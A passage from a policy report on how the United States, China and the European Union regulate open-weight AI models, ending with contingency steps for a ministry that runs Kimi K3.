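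Finally, a state can regulate users. It can ban a model from its own agencies, as the United States did with DeepSeek's models. It can also forbid companies to use a model or require them to disclose that they use it. Such rules work on organisations that face audits and lawsuits, but someone who runs a model offline at home is very unlikely to be caught.

### Why the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights

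In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models anywhere in the world if the models were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The rule did not apply to models whose weights were public.

The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. There was also a practical reason, since requiring a licence to export a model achieves little if anyone can download it. The rule therefore also exempted closed models no more powerful than the best published one. Just Security adds a political reason, which is that SB 1047, a California safety bill, had provoked an intense backlash by including open models before the governor vetoed it in 2024.

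The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and had not replaced it when Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026. This left the US government with improvised measures, such as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to NCUSCR, an American committee on relations with China, the order was the first time the government had treated a frontier model, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item.

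A government can issue an export order to a developer that keeps a model on its own servers, but export law mostly doesn't cover a developer that has already published its weights. The Chinese lawyers Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, in an article that Cheung and Wang describe, conclude that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publishing them under American law, so Chinese models can spread in ways that US regulators find hard to block.

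### Obstacles to a download ban

Export controls govern what leaves a country, so a US ban on downloading foreign models such as Kimi K3 would need a different legal basis. In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to prohibit importing AI models, including open ones, from China and exporting them there. An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act, was aimed at American developers and, according to Just Security, could effectively have stopped them from releasing open weights. Neither bill has become law.

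The US president can also restrict dealings with foreign companies under emergency economic powers. But Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from those powers, and in 2020 judges relied on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company that hosts Chinese weights would probably argue that the exemption covers weights too.

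A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for weights is weaker, since a training program produces them and nobody can read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In older film censorship cases, the courts required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. A security review that could last indefinitely would be hard to defend by that standard.

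In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) opposes a ban because American companies have good reasons to use Chinese open-weight models. He also relays a claim by an Axios source close to the administration that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban.

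### What Washington is considering instead

In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that copied American models by distillation. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. To Uren, it seemed certain that Washington would add some Chinese companies to the list. Four months later, officials had not yet punished any, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

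Adding a developer to the Commerce Department's Entity List would do little to keep people from using its models, because a listing restricts what the company can buy, not what it gives away. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used after its break-in, and GLM-5.3.

Treasury sanctions would be more serious, since they generally forbid Americans to deal with the sanctioned company at all. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could not sign or keep the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires. GLM-5.3's MIT licence requires no such agreement, so if Zhipu were sanctioned, a host could argue that it was not dealing with the company.

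Congress could also make hosts liable for serving Chinese models or for harm that customers do with them. Small hosts would probably drop the models quickly because they could not afford the lawsuits. This idea has not become a rule, and as of 20 November American companies could still rent Chinese models from American hosts. Airbnb says it uses its few Chinese models only through such hosts.

The administration's newest idea would instead place a duty on companies that use Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies disclose that use on their websites. This would include Airbnb, which runs a customer-service agent on Qwen. The aim is to discourage use without a restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan would go ahead or become a formal rule.

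A rule restricting the use of Chinese open weights would have to say whether it covers models derived from them. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a bank whose programmers use Composer 2 relies on Chinese weights indirectly. Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it runs. If the rule left out derivatives, companies could avoid it by renting a modified model under an American name. Including them would require companies to know what every model in their software was built on, and many don't. The government might struggle with this too. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

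Disclosure would still be useful to foreign governments, even though it would not bind them. A ministry that buys software from an American company could find out whether the software contains a Chinese model.

### China's draft of 16 October 2026

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26.

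Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex, and the ministry's explanation in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) describe the main AI entries and exceptions.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service; high-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI |
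| Restricted | Core technology of the largest or best models; models trained on "important data"; advanced agents; AI-assisted searches for software flaws; design of advanced AI chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Restricted, but with an automatic licence | New open-source releases; models a Chinese company runs on its own cloud abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
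| Not covered | Access through an API, app or website; lightweight versions on users' devices; technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

In Chinese data-security law, "core data" is data that bears on matters such as national security and critical parts of the economy. "Important data" is the category one level below.

A model counts as one of the largest or best if it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations when the company exports it. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as exceeding 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The published versions of these models could use the exemption for public technology, except for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.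 Token Runner is more cautious, noting that the ministry names no models.

These tests measure danger poorly. GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking, but its size is less than a sixth of the limit. It might still qualify through its ranking, or through the entry on searching for software flaws if that entry covers general-purpose models.

For other countries, the most important part of the rules is how they treat new open releases. Only technology that is already public is exempt, although some reports say simply that open-source technology is exempt. A new release above the thresholds would need a licence, but the ministry promises to issue it automatically and to clear exports more or less as soon as companies report them. That promise covers restricted technologies, so a company presumably could not avoid an outright prohibition by publishing the weights.

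Most of this is not yet in force, but since 16 October a Chinese company has had to register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. On the form, the company must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value. These questions were designed for a sale between two companies and are a poor fit for a file that anyone can download.

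DeepSeek and MiniMax have nevertheless registered open releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with state television. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an "approval", but registration only notifies the ministry of a company's activities and is not a licence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the size limit, on 4 November, so the draft has not stopped such releases.

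The ministry accepted comments until 15 November. Token Runner found no final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October, and the thresholds could change before one is published.

### How the draft compares with Chen Bing's proposal

In May 2026, Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed three levels of control at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would file basic, general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

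The October draft has a similar structure but is more lenient at the two lower levels. It places no requirements on technology below the thresholds, not even a filing. It puts frontier models on the restricted list, as Chen wanted, but it licenses open releases automatically, so a security assessment would have little effect.

At the top level, both would keep some technology in the country. The draft mostly identifies this technology by the data a model learned from or the customer it serves, so a very capable model trained on ordinary public text would usually qualify for an automatic licence. Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, would instead bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The draft has no such general test of capability.

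It is also milder than what officials had discussed. In July, according to The Wire China (2026), the commerce ministry's talks with leading developers included the option of barring public release of their most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security nevertheless saw the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights, in its October analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

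*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that open releases from China have continued, even though observers have predicted a more closed system since January 2025. But the draft would give Beijing a legal tool it has lacked. Once frontier models are on the restricted list, the ministry could slow a release by ending automatic licences and reviewing each case, and foreign governments might get little warning.

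### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some of the duties it places on other general-purpose model developers. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

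To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement or set limits based on the number of users. Kimi K3's licence would therefore probably not qualify, but GLM-5.3's MIT licence should.

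The relief also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 104 billion active parameters, the number of tokens that reaches the threshold is

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion.

Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro has very likely crossed the threshold. If so, its developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever the licence. The relief therefore mostly benefits smaller models. China's threshold is ten times higher, and on the same estimate K3.1 Pro would need 160 trillion training tokens to reach it.

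These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers could put real pressure on a company that sells to Europeans. A laboratory in Beijing with no European business could ignore a fine, though hosts in Europe would probably stop offering its model.

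A ministry has duties of its own when it builds a service on an open model. It must tell citizens who talk to the assistant that they are dealing with a machine. A system that helps decide who receives welfare benefits will count as high-risk, with no exemption for open-source software. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. Fine-tuning rarely makes a ministry responsible for the model itself, because the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing used for the original training, far more than a run the size of Sunflower's uses.

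### A ministry that already runs Kimi K3

Suppose the finance ministry downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 and now uses it to draft replies to taxpayers. The ministry would keep the model under all three regimes, because the weights are on its own servers.

The Chinese draft would not affect that copy, because the weights were public before October. The ministry could lose access to later models if Beijing replaced automatic licences with real reviews. It could also lose help with anything unpublished. If Moonshot installed a restricted, unreleased version on the ministry's servers, the draft would treat this as an export, but it would not cover access to the same version through Moonshot's API. The rules therefore favour the arrangement that gives the ministry less control. Members of WAICO, China's AI co-operation body, are promised easier access to technology for joint projects, but the ministry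 has not explained how that would work.

American measures would mostly affect the services and hardware around the model. Sanctions on Moonshot could drive away an American contractor or the American host that the finance ministry uses when its own servers are full. They might also make banks unwilling to handle payments to Moonshot. The ministry may also need American permission to get replacement chips, and Washington could attach conditions.

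Inside the EU, the ministry would mainly have more paperwork. An order to withdraw K3 from the market would be addressed to Moonshot and could remove the model from European hosts. The ministry would still have its copy, but officials would have to justify using a model the Commission had found unsafe.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised users in July to stop taking future Chinese releases for granted. The finance ministry can prepare cheaply while everything is still available:

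- Save the complete weights, with the files that convert text to tokens, any code that came with them and the exact version of the program that runs the model. Keep two copies in different buildings, and check them against the developer's published checksums.
- Save the licence as it stood on the day of the download.
- Collect any training examples, tests or weights that a contractor still holds.
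- Have a tested second model from another country ready.
- Buy spare parts for the server, or reserve capacity with a host outside American and Chinese jurisdiction.

Storage costs very little, since all of K3 fits on a single two-terabyte drive. Spare chips are expensive, so a ministry with little money might choose a smaller reserve model that runs on machines it already owns.

If the ministry plans to run K3 for other public bodies, it should also settle any doubts about the licence now, because sanctions or a Chinese review could make it much harder to reach an agreement with Moonshot.
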